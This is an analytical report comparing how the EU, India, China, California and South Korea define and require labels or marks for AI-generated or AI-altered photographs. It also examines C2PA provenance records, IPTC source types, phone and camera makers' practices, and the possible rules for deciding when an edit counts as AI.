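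The final text also excludes routine or good-faith editing. The examples listed in the ministry's published answers, as reported in India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026), include enhancement, technical correction, colour adjustment and noise reduction. An edit is excluded only if it does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent the substance, context, or meaning" of the content. This is close to the European Commission's condition that noise reduction must preserve meaning and substance, but India has put it in the rules themselves and not only in guidelines.

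*What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), a newspaper explainer, reports that photographs a camera app retouches automatically fall outside the definition. This is reasonable for the denoised night shot. The moon shot probably falls outside for another reason, because the moon is not an individual and is not usually an event. A night-mode photograph that shows a 3 on a licence plate as an 8 is harder to classify. If it records an accident, the change misrepresents the substance of an event and should not be exempt just because the camera made it automatically.

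The words "good faith" have no counterpart in the EU's exceptions. They make the editor's intention relevant, but a platform can see only the picture. *The fine print of perfection* (Bose, 2026) reports that social media companies are struggling with the exemption. It quotes a legal expert who considers the definition deliberately broad and says that any AI-altered content that looks real technically fits it. Good photographs look real, so whether the definition covers an AI-altered picture of people or events depends almost entirely on the exemption.

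The duties fall on companies. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-generated content and combating deepfakes* (2026), an intermediary whose tools produce permitted synthetic content must ensure that the content carries a prominent label. Large social media companies must also ask users to declare such content, check the declarations and ensure that the label appears. A private person who uploads a falsified photograph to one of these platforms is therefore asked whether it is synthetic, which EU law does not require anyone to ask. It is less clear whether a phone maker is an intermediary when its camera software runs on the phone and the company never handles the picture.

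Because the definition refers only to a computer, it also covers the rally photograph filled out with a clone tool, which falls outside Article 50 of the AI Act.

### China

China has the widest definition of the four and the least guidance on ordinary editing. Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information generated or synthesised with AI. The definition has no threshold for the size of a change, no test of what viewers would believe and no exemption for editing. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025.

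China's labeling rules for AI-generated content require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that users can plainly perceive, such as words on the picture. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it. An older regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), usually called the Deep Synthesis Provisions in English, determines which pictures need an explicit label. It has applied since 10 January 2023.

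China's Provisions define deep synthesis partly by a list of technologies. The list puts image enhancement and restoration alongside image generation, so the definition covers enhancement too. Face replacement is in a separate entry on biometric features. Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark to content that people generate or edit with their services. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public. The article lists services that generate or swap faces, and ends with a general entry for services that generate or significantly change content. Providers of other deep synthesis services only have to offer users a labelling function.

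The degree of change therefore matters for the visible label but not for the hidden one, although there is some doubt about the hidden one. Article 16 of the Provisions refers to edited content, while the Measures refer only to generated or synthesised content. A photograph that a network has only sharpened is certainly edited, but calling it synthesised is a stretch. An authority could still defend that reading by relying on the list of technologies.

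Both instruments apply to providers of internet information services. An online app that swaps faces on a server is such a service, but a denoiser that runs inside a phone without a connection does not seem to be one. The rules could therefore cover a network in an online editor but not the same network in a camera. The Measures still require users who publish generated or synthesised content online to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the EU's labelling duty, this one has no exclusion for private users.

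China's mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day as the Measures and governs the form of the labels. A written label must mention AI and state that the content is generated or synthesised. On a picture, the characters must be at least 5% as high as the shorter side, or 150 pixels on a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph. The required wording has no separate term for editing, so a group photo with one replaced face carries the same kind of notice as a wholly invented image.

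### California

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) became operative on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and changed less than two months later. The original text applied to companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. It required them to put a latent disclosure, a hidden mark, in images, video and audio that their systems "created", and to offer users a visible label for content that the systems had created or altered.

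SB 1000, which amended the Act, took effect when the Secretary of State chaptered it on 30 September 2026. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the hidden mark now covers content "created or altered, except by minor modification" by the company's generative system. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million users, so the Act now binds anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in the state. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the other changes, including the end of the duty to offer a visible label.

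Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, explained the retreat from visible labels in *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He worried that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content suspect, whether or not that is true. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is still the quickest way for a consumer to learn where a picture came from.

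The Act defines a minor modification by a closed list:

- a change to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- conversion to another file format
- "denoising and removal of background noise in audio"

Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the list has no condition about meaning, so it is much easier to build into software, because a developer knows which operation each button performs. It also produces odd results. Removing a speck of dust with generative fill is not on the list, so the program has to mark the picture. Colourising a black-and-white photograph can pass as a change to colour, however wrong the new colours are.

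The last entry is ambiguous about whether it covers the night shot. If "in audio" modifies only "removal of background noise", denoising a photograph is exempt. If it modifies the whole phrase, the entry covers only sound, and a maker would need another reason not to mark the photograph. It probably has one, because the Act defines a generative system as AI that can generate synthetic content emulating its training data. A denoiser trained to minimise error hardly fits that definition, though one trained for realism fits it much better.

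"Scaling" could cause a bigger dispute, because a phone maker could argue that a generative zoom only enlarges a picture. The legislature more likely meant ordinary resizing, and a court could hold that the exemption covers the enlargement but not the feathers or letters that a diffusion model adds. The list does not make that distinction. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy also criticised the exclusion of minor modifications while the bill was before the committee, but the legislature kept it.

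The hidden mark must record the provider, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. Unlike a bare "AI" label, this distinguishes a generated photograph from an edited one. However, it puts the removed dust and the added woman in the house photograph in the same category, because both are alterations. Each day of violation can cost a company $5,000. The Act does not require private users or publishers to label anything.

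#### Platforms and cameras

From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data (information in or attached to a file about its origin) and show users what it indicates. The current wording, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), refers to content that a generative system "generated or substantially altered" or that a camera captured. The Act does not define "substantially", and the mark that the provider adds does not have to record how large a change was. A platform that wanted to ignore trivial edits might therefore lack the information to identify them.

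From 1 January 2028, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices to give users the option of a hidden disclosure that records the manufacturer, the device and its version, and the time and date. The disclosure must be on by default, as far as this is technically feasible and accepted technical standards allow. SB 1000 did not amend this section. The duty covers only devices that a maker first produces for sale in California on or after that date, so it does not apply to a phone launched in 2026, even if shops still sell it in 2028.

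The required disclosure does not cover how the camera processed the picture. A 2028 phone that adds craters to a photo of the moon would correctly record in the file that it captured the picture at a certain time, and viewers may take that as proof that the craters came through the lens. The file discloses the alteration only if the network that drew the craters counts as a generative system, because the maker is then also a provider and has to add the other mark.

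#### Election laws with an exemption for minor changes

California had already exempted small edits in two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 (2024) required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content during the months before a vote, and AB 2839 (2024) prohibited people from distributing it. Both laws covered media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record, but exempted media with only minor modifications, such as changes to brightness or contrast or the removal of background noise, if the perceived content and meaning did not change significantly.

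The election laws attach a condition about meaning to their examples, which the AI Transparency Act does not. The difference suits the way each law works. A court would apply the election laws to one advertisement in context, while software has to apply the AI Transparency Act to millions of pictures before anyone publishes them. The election laws' "reasonable person" standard is also narrower than the Commission's test for deep fakes, under which misleading children or elderly viewers may be enough.

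The exemption has had little practical effect because litigation has blocked both laws, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2026. AB 2355, a third law from the same year as those two, was not blocked and requires clear disclosures on campaign material altered with AI.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Shin & Kim identifies three duties in Article 31. A business that offers a product using generative AI must tell users in advance. It must also label output that generative AI produced. If it uses an AI system to provide sounds, images or video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality", it must notify people or label the output in a way that they clearly recognise.

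Korean law bases the duty to label generative output on the tool used, but has a separate duty for output that viewers would find hard to distinguish from reality. The second test works well for an invented face but badly for an enhanced photograph, which is hard to distinguish from reality because most of it is a recording of reality. The text refers to "virtual" sounds, images and video, so a camera maker has a good argument that a cleaner picture of a real street does not qualify. That argument is weaker for a face-swapped group photo, whose scene may never have existed.

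Article 31 contains no exemption for editing. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the Act gives little detail about the scope of its duties or which company in the supply chain each duty binds, and leaves much of this to the decree and the ministry's guidelines. The guidelines, described in The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, distinguish content that stays within a service from content that people share outside it. They require a label that people can recognise on deepfakes and similar material that could cause serious confusion. The ministry released a revised version on 27 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations* (2026).

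Anime News Network reports that makers of webtoons, comics drawn for phones, were asking whether partial use of AI, such as for backgrounds, colouring or editing, would trigger disclosure. A photographer who uses generative fill to extend a beach could ask the same question. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government has suspended fines for at least a year, so the risk for companies is small for now.

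Only AI businesses have these duties, and a person does not become one merely by making a picture with an editing tool and publishing it. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the ministry aims to impose only the minimum necessary regulation.

### The four test pictures under each law

The table applies each law to the company that makes the camera or editing tool. "Mark" means a hidden, machine-readable sign, and "label" means a visible one. The table covers two cases of the generative-fill edit, removing sensor dust and adding a person who was not there. It omits the American election laws because none of the four pictures is campaign material.

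| Test picture | EU | India | China | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised night shot | Exempt if meaning and substance stay the same | Exempt on a similar condition | Unclear: enhancement is on the list, but a camera may not be an online service | Probably no mark | Probably nothing, though no exemption names denoising |
| Moon shot | Probably exempt | Probably outside: no person or event | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear: is the network generative? | Unclear |
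| Face-swapped group photo | Mark | Unclear: good-faith edit or falsified event | Mark and label if an online service swaps the face; otherwise unclear | Unclear: is the software generative? | Unclear, but a label is likelier than for the moon |
| Generative fill, dust removed | Exempt | Exempt | Mark in an online editor; label doubtful | Mark | Unclear |
| Generative fill, person added | Mark | Label | Mark and label in an online editor | Mark | Label |

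All five give the same result only for the added person. Generative AI made her, she changes what the picture shows, and viewers would take her for real, so it does not matter which of these facts a law relies on.

Dust removal uses the same generative model as the added woman but has no effect on what viewers believe. California requires a mark because the tool is generative and dust removal is not on its list of exceptions. The Commission and the Indian ministry judge the edit by its effect on the content and do not require one. The face swap can mislead viewers but uses only real faces, so a law that depends on the use of a generative system may not cover it. Google's software could become subject to California's Act if, for instance, a new version used a generative model to blend the seams, a change no user would notice.

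The legal status of the moon photo is unclear nearly everywhere because no legislator had it in mind. Each law assumes either that AI made the picture or that someone edited an existing one. A camera that recognises its subject and adds learned detail is partly generating and partly editing before a picture exists.

The laws also differ in whom they bind. China's rules apply to online services, India's to intermediaries, and the EU's to providers and deployers. If a hobbyist posts the picture with the added woman, Chinese law requires a declaration from the hobbyist, Indian law requires a large platform to ask for one, and EU and Californian law require nothing from the hobbyist.

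The technical rules for marking AI images in California and the EU are converging. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the working group behind the marking part of the EU's Code of Practice, who said that California's Act helped them define their rules and that the two are aligned. A company can therefore build one kind of mark for both markets, but the lists of exempt edits still differ. The cheapest option for a maker of editing software is to mark every use of generative fill in every market. European photographers who used it only to remove dust would then find AI marks on their pictures, and platforms would again receive the kind of signal that led Meta to label retouched photographs "Made with AI" in 2024.

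## Records of how a picture was made

The laws described so far all require a yes-or-no decision about whether a picture needs a mark or label. In a provenance record, the camera and each editing program instead record what they did to the picture, and readers judge for themselves whether it matters. Someone looking at the photograph of the house could learn that a phone took it, that its owner cropped it and that a generative model later added something.

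Most records of how a picture was made follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with Google on its steering committee. The records are publicly known as Content Credentials. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out how software creates the records, signs them and makes tampering evident, but it does not settle what counts as an AI-generated image.

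### Inside a manifest

C2PA calls one signed record a manifest, and a program normally stores it inside the picture file. The camera or editor builds it in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One assertion may list actions such as capture, cropping or a generative edit, and another may give the time.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short value that a formula derives from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The program stores the hash as a further assertion, which binds the manifest to that file.
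3. It writes a claim, which names the software and refers to each assertion together with that assertion's own hash.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to a particular product, such as Google's camera app.

A program checks a picture by recalculating the hashes and verifying the signature. If someone has changed the capture time, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they have also changed the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid. If they have changed the picture, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. A forger can delete the manifest or sign a new one, but can't alter the old one undetected without the original signer's key.

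An editor that supports the standard keeps the phone's manifest, refers to it as an ingredient and signs a new manifest for the changed picture. Readers who have only the final file can still verify the phone's signature, but they cannot compare the phone's hash with the original picture, so they rely on the editor to have checked it. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* also provides for redaction, which lets an editor remove an assertion from an earlier manifest, such as a location that would endanger a source. The new claim lists what was removed.

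A valid signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true or complete. Google tells Google Photos users that Content Credentials do not reveal whether a photo is real or fake.

### The press industry's source types

To describe a picture's origin in terms that mean the same thing everywhere, C2PA records can use a vocabulary from the IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry. The vocabulary describes only how a picture was made. According to the IPTC, it deliberately has no term "deepfake" because it does not cover intent.

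These are the main terms in IPTC's *Digital Source Type*:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | "captured from a real-life source using a digital camera or digital recording device" |
| Multi-frame computational capture | Several frames from a real-life source, which the device automatically merges "using digital signal processing techniques and/or non-generative AI" |
| Algorithmically-altered media | "Modification or correction by algorithm without changing the main content of the media", which a human starts or configures |
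| Composite of captured elements | A mix of "several elements that are all captures of real life" |
| Edited using Generative AI | "Augmentation, correction or enhancement using a Generative AI model", such as filling a gap or extending the frame |
| Composite including generative AI elements | A mix of "several elements, at least one of which is Generative AI" |
| Created using Generative AI | Media "created algorithmically using an Artificial Intelligence model trained on captured content" |

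IPTC added the term for multi-frame capture in September 2024 and gives HDR processing in phone apps as an example. On the same day, it retired a term for photographs with "minor human edits" and replaced it with one that covers all human edits made with non-generative tools, however large.

It is unclear whether the denoised night shot counts as multi-frame computational capture, because the definition requires "non-generative AI" and the vocabulary does not explain that phrase. A denoiser trained only to minimise error probably qualifies. One trained with an adversarial loss may not, because generative adversarial networks are trained in the same way, and IPTC gave them as its example when it explained the term for media created using generative AI. Photos of the same dark street from two phones could therefore need different terms, depending on how engineers trained each phone's denoiser.

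How to classify the moon shot also depends on whether Samsung's detail enhancement engine is generative. If it is, the picture belongs under "Edited using Generative AI", whose definition includes enhancement; otherwise it is a computational capture like any other night photograph. Samsung's account of the engine does not settle this, because a convolutional network can be generative or non-generative. Google's zoom uses a diffusion model, so its pictures belong under generative editing even if every detail is correct.

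The face-swapped group photo fits "Composite of captured elements" almost perfectly, since every face in it comes from a real frame. This term is more informative than any of the legal categories, because readers can learn from it that the picture combines recordings, without being led to think that AI invented someone. But a maker could also choose "multi-frame computational capture", because the phone merges several frames automatically. That would put the changed smiles in the same category as ordinary HDR, since the definitions do not separate merging frames to reduce noise from merging them to change an expression.

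Both examples of generative fill, the removed dust and the added woman, count as "edited using generative AI", a term IPTC introduced for pictures that people alter by filling gaps or extending the frame. The term is accurate in both cases but does not show whether the change matters. A reader can judge that only if the manifest lists the operation, such as "object removed", or keeps a small copy of the earlier version.

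The definitions also overlap. Taken literally, the definition of media created using generative AI covers any picture produced by a network trained on photographs, including the output of a denoiser that changes very little. Only the term's name limits it to generative models. The definition of algorithmically-altered media refers to "main content", which raises the question of which parts of a picture matter. The European Commission answers that question by looking at meaning and substance. The digits of a distant licence plate are usually not the main content of a street photograph, but they could be if the photograph shows a crime scene.

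### What phones and cameras write into files

Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 camera app attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of how a picture was made, to every JPEG photo. The description in the record depends on the capture mode. If someone later edits such a photo in Google Photos, the app adds the edit to the record, whether or not the tool uses AI. If a picture has no record, Google Photos creates one only when the user saves an AI edit.

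The details view in Google Photos summarizes how a picture was made. For an ordinary Pixel 10 photograph, the summary reads "Media captured with a camera". After edits with generative tools such as Magic Eraser, which create new pixels, it reads "Edited with AI tools". Cropping and rotating count as edits with non-AI tools. If another company's app has not recorded whether an edit used AI, the summary reads "May have been edited by AI tools".

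Google thus draws the line at new pixels from generative AI. This rule is easy to program and stricter than the Commission's. Removing a speck of sensor dust with Magic Eraser produces an AI entry, although the guidelines exempt that edit from marking. The entry does less harm than a public label would, since only people who look up the details see it.

When Samsung introduced Content Credentials with the Galaxy S25 in January 2025, it attached them to pictures that users had edited with AI but not to unedited photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025). Android Authority lists the tools Samsung named, including Generative Edit, Sketch to Image and Portrait Studio, and describes a visible label in the lower left corner that reads "AI-generated content". PhoneArena reports that Samsung later added Content Credentials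 to older Galaxy phones.

PetaPixel found that removing a lens flare with Samsung's AI tool also added the visible text and the record. Flare is an optical fault, so removing it resembles the repairs that the Commission exempts. The list of tools does not include Scene Optimizer, which adds the craters to the moon shot, and a picture straight from the Galaxy S25's camera carried no record, so the detail that Scene Optimizer adds apparently goes undisclosed.

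After a question session with four Samsung smartphone executives, Hollister (2026) had the impression that they felt little urgency about protecting real pictures (*AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung’s selling tickets*).

Apple has taken up AI labelling and camera verification separately. TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reports that iOS 27 uses SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to identify photographs altered with AI. In August, a test version of the software also contained references to "Apple Reference Image", a feature for confirming that an iPhone camera had taken a picture. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* describes it as an opt-in mode with a check on Apple's servers, and says it would probably not work with other makers' records. Apple had not confirmed the feature at that point.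 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* argues that few iPhone users would need it.

Makers of professional cameras sell signing mainly to the press. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and verifies a picture's history. It works with two models, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. The newsroom knows who took the picture and can ask for the original file, so the record supports checks that editors already make.

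### The case for certifying real photographs

PetaPixel argues that Samsung's approach is backward. A forger gains by removing a mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated, because the picture then looks like any other, but gains nothing by removing a camera's signature. If cameras signed every real photograph, nobody would have to track down fakes, because fakes would lack a signature. This also answers the common complaint that anyone can delete the metadata.

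Lynch and Hanna, writing for Google, make a similar case. They want to classify media by whether they come with verifiable proof of how they were made, instead of as "AI" or "not AI". They also point to research showing that labelling only synthetic pictures makes unlabelled ones seem genuine, although the effect that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured was small.

The argument is strongest for news and evidence, where photographers want to be believed and will accept some trouble for it. It is weaker as a general rule because it depends on nearly everyone taking part. Suppose a feed contains 900 honest photographs and 100 AI fakes without a camera signature. If a tenth of the honest photographs have a valid signature, 810 remain unsigned, and 11% of all unsigned pictures are fakes. That is barely more than the 10% in the whole feed, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture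 is fake. If nine-tenths of the honest photographs are signed, only 90 remain unsigned, and 53% of all unsigned pictures are fakes.

By then, however, viewers would usually doubt unsigned pictures from honest people, such as owners of old or cheap phones, people who scan prints, and witnesses who removed the record for their own safety. Supporters can reply that a missing signature should count only as missing evidence, as it does today. But then a forger loses little by leaving the signature out, and signing no longer has its main advantage over marking AI pictures.

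Privacy is a further objection. If a phone signed all its pictures with one key, anyone could link a photograph posted under a real name to one the same person posted anonymously. Google addresses this by using each key and certificate for only one picture. Its certification authority checks that the phone and app are genuine without requiring a user account, and Google states that it keeps no logs of internet addresses that could lead back to the user. Other makers do not have to take these precautions.

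WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice addressed privacy in two provisions on marking but not in the one on signed metadata. It argued that data protection law was not enough because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata. The final Code encourages providers to leave out privacy-sensitive information.

Signing also costs money. C2PA's current highest security level requires a phone that can prove that its hardware, operating system and app are genuine, and Google keeps the keys in a dedicated security chip. Publishers have to adapt their systems so that resizing or captioning a picture does not break the chain. IPTC (2026) lists cost among the most common questions from broadcasters, publishers and news agencies about the standard.

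Even a careful record may not reach the reader. An article on Mondaq notes that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. A screenshot also makes a new file without the old record. The recovery data that researchers in Toronto proposed for undoing AI enhancement would be lost in the same way. Platforms could prevent some of this by preserving the records, and C2PA reported that TikTok had joined its steering committee in July 2026. Until most platforms preserve them, most unsigned pictures online will be ones that lost their signatures when software processed them.

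The main objection is that a signature shows only that a photo has not changed since it was signed. PetaPixel considers it "very easy to prove a photo is real and unchanged", but a phone signs after its processing pipeline has finished. The security checks that Lynch and Hanna describe cover the device, the app and the key, not how much detail the networks added. A signed moon shot would be unchanged since signing and still have craters that the exposure did not record. California's duty on cameras from 2028 has the same gap. Certifying photographs therefore leaves the camera maker to decide what counts as AI-generated when it chooses a source type.

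### Signed pictures that mislead

Nikon offered its signing service, aimed mainly at media organisations, with an update for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a fault, after a photographer known as Horshack showed that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture that was not an authentic capture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports a later demonstration of the same fault with an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

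Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued and work on a fix. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service.

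Revocation also works only if the programs that check pictures look for it. C2PA's own software included code to do this, but PetaPixel found that online checking tools still accepted pictures from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. heise online's *Photo news* compares the certificates to those that secure websites, which owners also have to renew and can withdraw. Nikon could not repair other companies' tools, so readers could still see a forged picture pass as verified. The revocation also affected photographers who had used the service honestly, because a stricter tool might now reject their pictures.

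A camera that is working correctly can still sign a fake if someone displays the fake on a good monitor and photographs it. The signature is valid because the camera did capture light from a real object. IPTC has a separate term for screen captures, but it covers screenshots, not photographs of a monitor. In the blurred-moon experiment, a signing phone would have recorded an ordinary capture, although there was no moon in front of it. Camera makers can make the trick harder by storing distance measurements, which can reveal that the subject was a flat screen. Revoking the camera's certificate does not help, because the key has not been compromised.

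The records are still useful despite these cases. A forger has to get hold of a suitable camera, and a newsroom that compares a signed picture with others from the same event will often notice a fake. But the cases are a reason to treat a record as a statement by an identified source, not as proof of what happened.

### Layers of marking under the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) combines a signed record with a simpler mark that is harder to lose. It is based on the premise that no single technique currently meets the Act's four requirements, at least for content that can spread online. Providers who sign the Code therefore commit to at least two layers of marking for images.

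The metadata layer must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and must include a digital signature and, where the time is available to the system, a time stamp. The Code does not name a standard, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria. The other layer is an imperceptible watermark in the picture itself that must be difficult to separate from the content. Providers may add fingerprints or logs of their output, but these are not enough on their own. Providers can also use other techniques instead, or even just one, if they can prove that the result is at least as good.

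One layer is enough for AI in a physical product that mainly gives instructions and keeps its output inside the device. The Commission gives car navigation systems as an example. A phone camera does not qualify for this exception because people take photographs to share them.

Under the Code, providers of AI editors also undertake to keep the metadata already in a signed photograph, as far as this is technically feasible and open standards make the metadata recognisable. Providers must prohibit users from deliberately removing the marks. The phone's signature should therefore survive when a model adds a woman to the front step, and readers could see both the original capture and the edit.

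But recording a picture's editing history is optional. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage providers to record the name of the AI system, the company, the time and the type of operation, such as object removal, and they recommend combining several operations into one entry. The European Commission's guidelines do not require a full history either, although providers may use provenance records to comply. An editing program can therefore meet its duty by stating only that AI manipulated the picture, even though provenance records were supposed to give more than a yes-or-no answer.

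Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the first draft required publishers to distinguish fully AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The final text drops this classification and instead offers three optional icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that leads to further information.

The layers also differ in how much information they can carry. Detail about the edit is mainly in the metadata, which an upload may strip, while the watermark that survives may show only that AI was involved. C2PA's format could solve this by letting a watermark or fingerprint link to a stored copy of the full record. Someone has to keep that copy available for as long as the picture circulates, but the Code does not require anyone to do so.

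Signatories to the Code must offer a detector, usually free of charge, and may let it show what share of a picture AI changed and where. But a reader who doesn't know which company's tool made a picture has to try the detectors one after another. The Code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable sign in the picture that points to the right one. Garina (2026) writes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that common benchmarks do not exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests to show that the marks work.

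## Proposed lines and the ways around them

Readers can use a provenance record to judge an edit for themselves, but a company that has to mark pictures needs a rule for deciding which ones to mark. Legislators, platforms, press organisations and researchers have used or proposed six such rules. The table shows how each would classify the test pictures. Its examples of generative fill are two edits to the photograph of the house, one that removes a speck of sensor dust and one that adds a woman on the front step. "Yes" means the picture would count as AI-generated or AI-altered under the rule, whatever the law currently requires.

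| A picture counts if | Night shot | Moon shot | Face-swapped group photo | Dust removed | Woman added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a generative model worked on it | Only if the denoiser is generative | Only if the network is generative | Only if a generative model blends the seams | Yes | Yes |
| AI changed more than 5% of its pixels | Yes | Depends on the size of the moon in the frame | Usually no | No | No |
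| AI added detail that the sensor did not determine | Only where the network draws texture | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| AI changed its meaning | No, unless a face or character changes | No | Yes, if an expression changes | No | Yes |
| AI did more than assist a human edit | Unclear: nobody made an edit | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear: the software suggests the faces | No | Arguably no: the user chose what to add and where |
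| it would mislead viewers | Rarely | Rarely | Depends on where it appears | No | Yes, in most uses |

No two rows match. Even the added woman, the one case on which the EU, India, China, California and South Korea agree, falls outside two of the rules.

### Rules that software can apply

Google Photos applies the rule about generative models when it writes "Edited with AI tools" into a file. California's AI Transparency Act also applies it, but exempts a short list of edits. Software can always record which model ran, so nobody has to judge the picture. But the rule puts the removed dust in the same class as the added woman.

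The word "generative" also describes how engineers trained a network more than what the network did to the picture. In the earlier example of a pixel that covers two points, a network trained with a very light adversarial loss might return (102, 98), which looks like plain grey, and would still count as generative. The network trained only to minimise error would not count, even though it returned (68, 132), a much stronger invented contrast, when one scene was far more common than the other.

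*Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a narrower class. It describes a picture as a chain of operations that starts with a camera recording, computer graphics or AI synthesis. A picture is fully AI-generated only if its single starting point is AI synthesis and no editing follows. Photographing a monitor adds only transformations such as blur and colour shifts, so a photograph of an AI image on a screen is still AI-generated, even though a signing camera would certify it. But by the same logic, a street photograph that includes a printed poster counts as partially edited.

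The definition suits research on detectors, but it does not distinguish between the test pictures. Xu and colleagues count denoising and enlargement as editing, along with face swaps and smart fill, so all four pictures fall into the same class. They count colour interpolation as a transformation, like sharpening, so a phone network that interpolates colours and removes noise in one step belongs to both classes.

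A limit on the share of changed pixels is just as easy to compute, and it would give companies the clear threshold that EuroCommerce asked for. None of the five legal systems sets such a limit. Freshfields reports that the final Code of Practice does have a threshold for text length, requiring a watermark on free-form text only above 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

A share-based rule does exist for music. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) describes a detector that divides a YouTube upload into ten-second clips and estimates the probability that AI generated each one. If at least 33% of the clips reach a probability of 0.6, the upload counts as AI-generated; otherwise it counts as edited. The researchers chose 33% because it worked best on their validation data and because traces of AI may not show in every clip. The threshold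 therefore allows for clips the detector misses and is not a judgment about how much AI makes a song artificial.

No single percentage works for pictures. Denoising changes nearly every pixel, while the woman on the step covers very few. Counting only pixels that change a lot would let ordinary denoising pass, but any limit low enough to catch a changed digit on a distant licence plate would also catch the removal of a dust spot. In a 12-megapixel picture, a digit 20 pixels by 30 takes up 0.005%, while a square patch over a dust spot 60 pixels across takes up 0.03%.

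The rule about added detail underlies the masks that Punnappurath and colleagues proposed and World Press Photo's ban on tools that introduce new information. Of the proposed rules, it best matches the reason people rely on photographs, which is that light from the scene produced them. The camera maker can also apply it at capture without knowing what the scene really looked like. Its weakness is that some false pictures contain almost no invented detail, such as the group photo with a smile from another frame. If someone removes a man in a doorway from a photograph, the only invented detail is a harmless patch of plain wall, but the man's absence misleads the viewer.

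### Rules that need judgement

Meding and Sorge would exempt an edit if and only if the picture keeps its meaning, and the European Commission's guidelines and India's rules rely heavily on the same test. The test gives the right result for the dust and the woman, whatever tool made the edit, and it would catch the stylised pistol that a pixel average misses.

However, a picture can mean different things to different people. Suppose someone photographs a mole for a doctor, and the phone draws a clean edge where the sensor recorded a blurred one. Most people would describe both versions as a mole on an arm, but the doctor wants to know whether the edge is regular, so for the doctor the meaning has changed. The phone cannot determine who will view the picture. The test is also unstable, since the Commission reversed its view of colourising within two months.

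The AI Act exempts an "assistive function for standard editing". A tool could be said to assist whenever a person decides what the picture should show, since that person remains responsible for it and the choice of tool seems minor. By that standard, generative fill only assists, because the user who added the woman decided everything that mattered, including where she stands, what she wears and which version looked best. But when a phone denoises a night shot, nobody makes an edit, so there is no human work for the software to assist. Applied strictly, the rule would exempt the image with the invented woman but not the denoised street. The Commission avoids this result only by adding that standard editing must not generate new content or change meaning.

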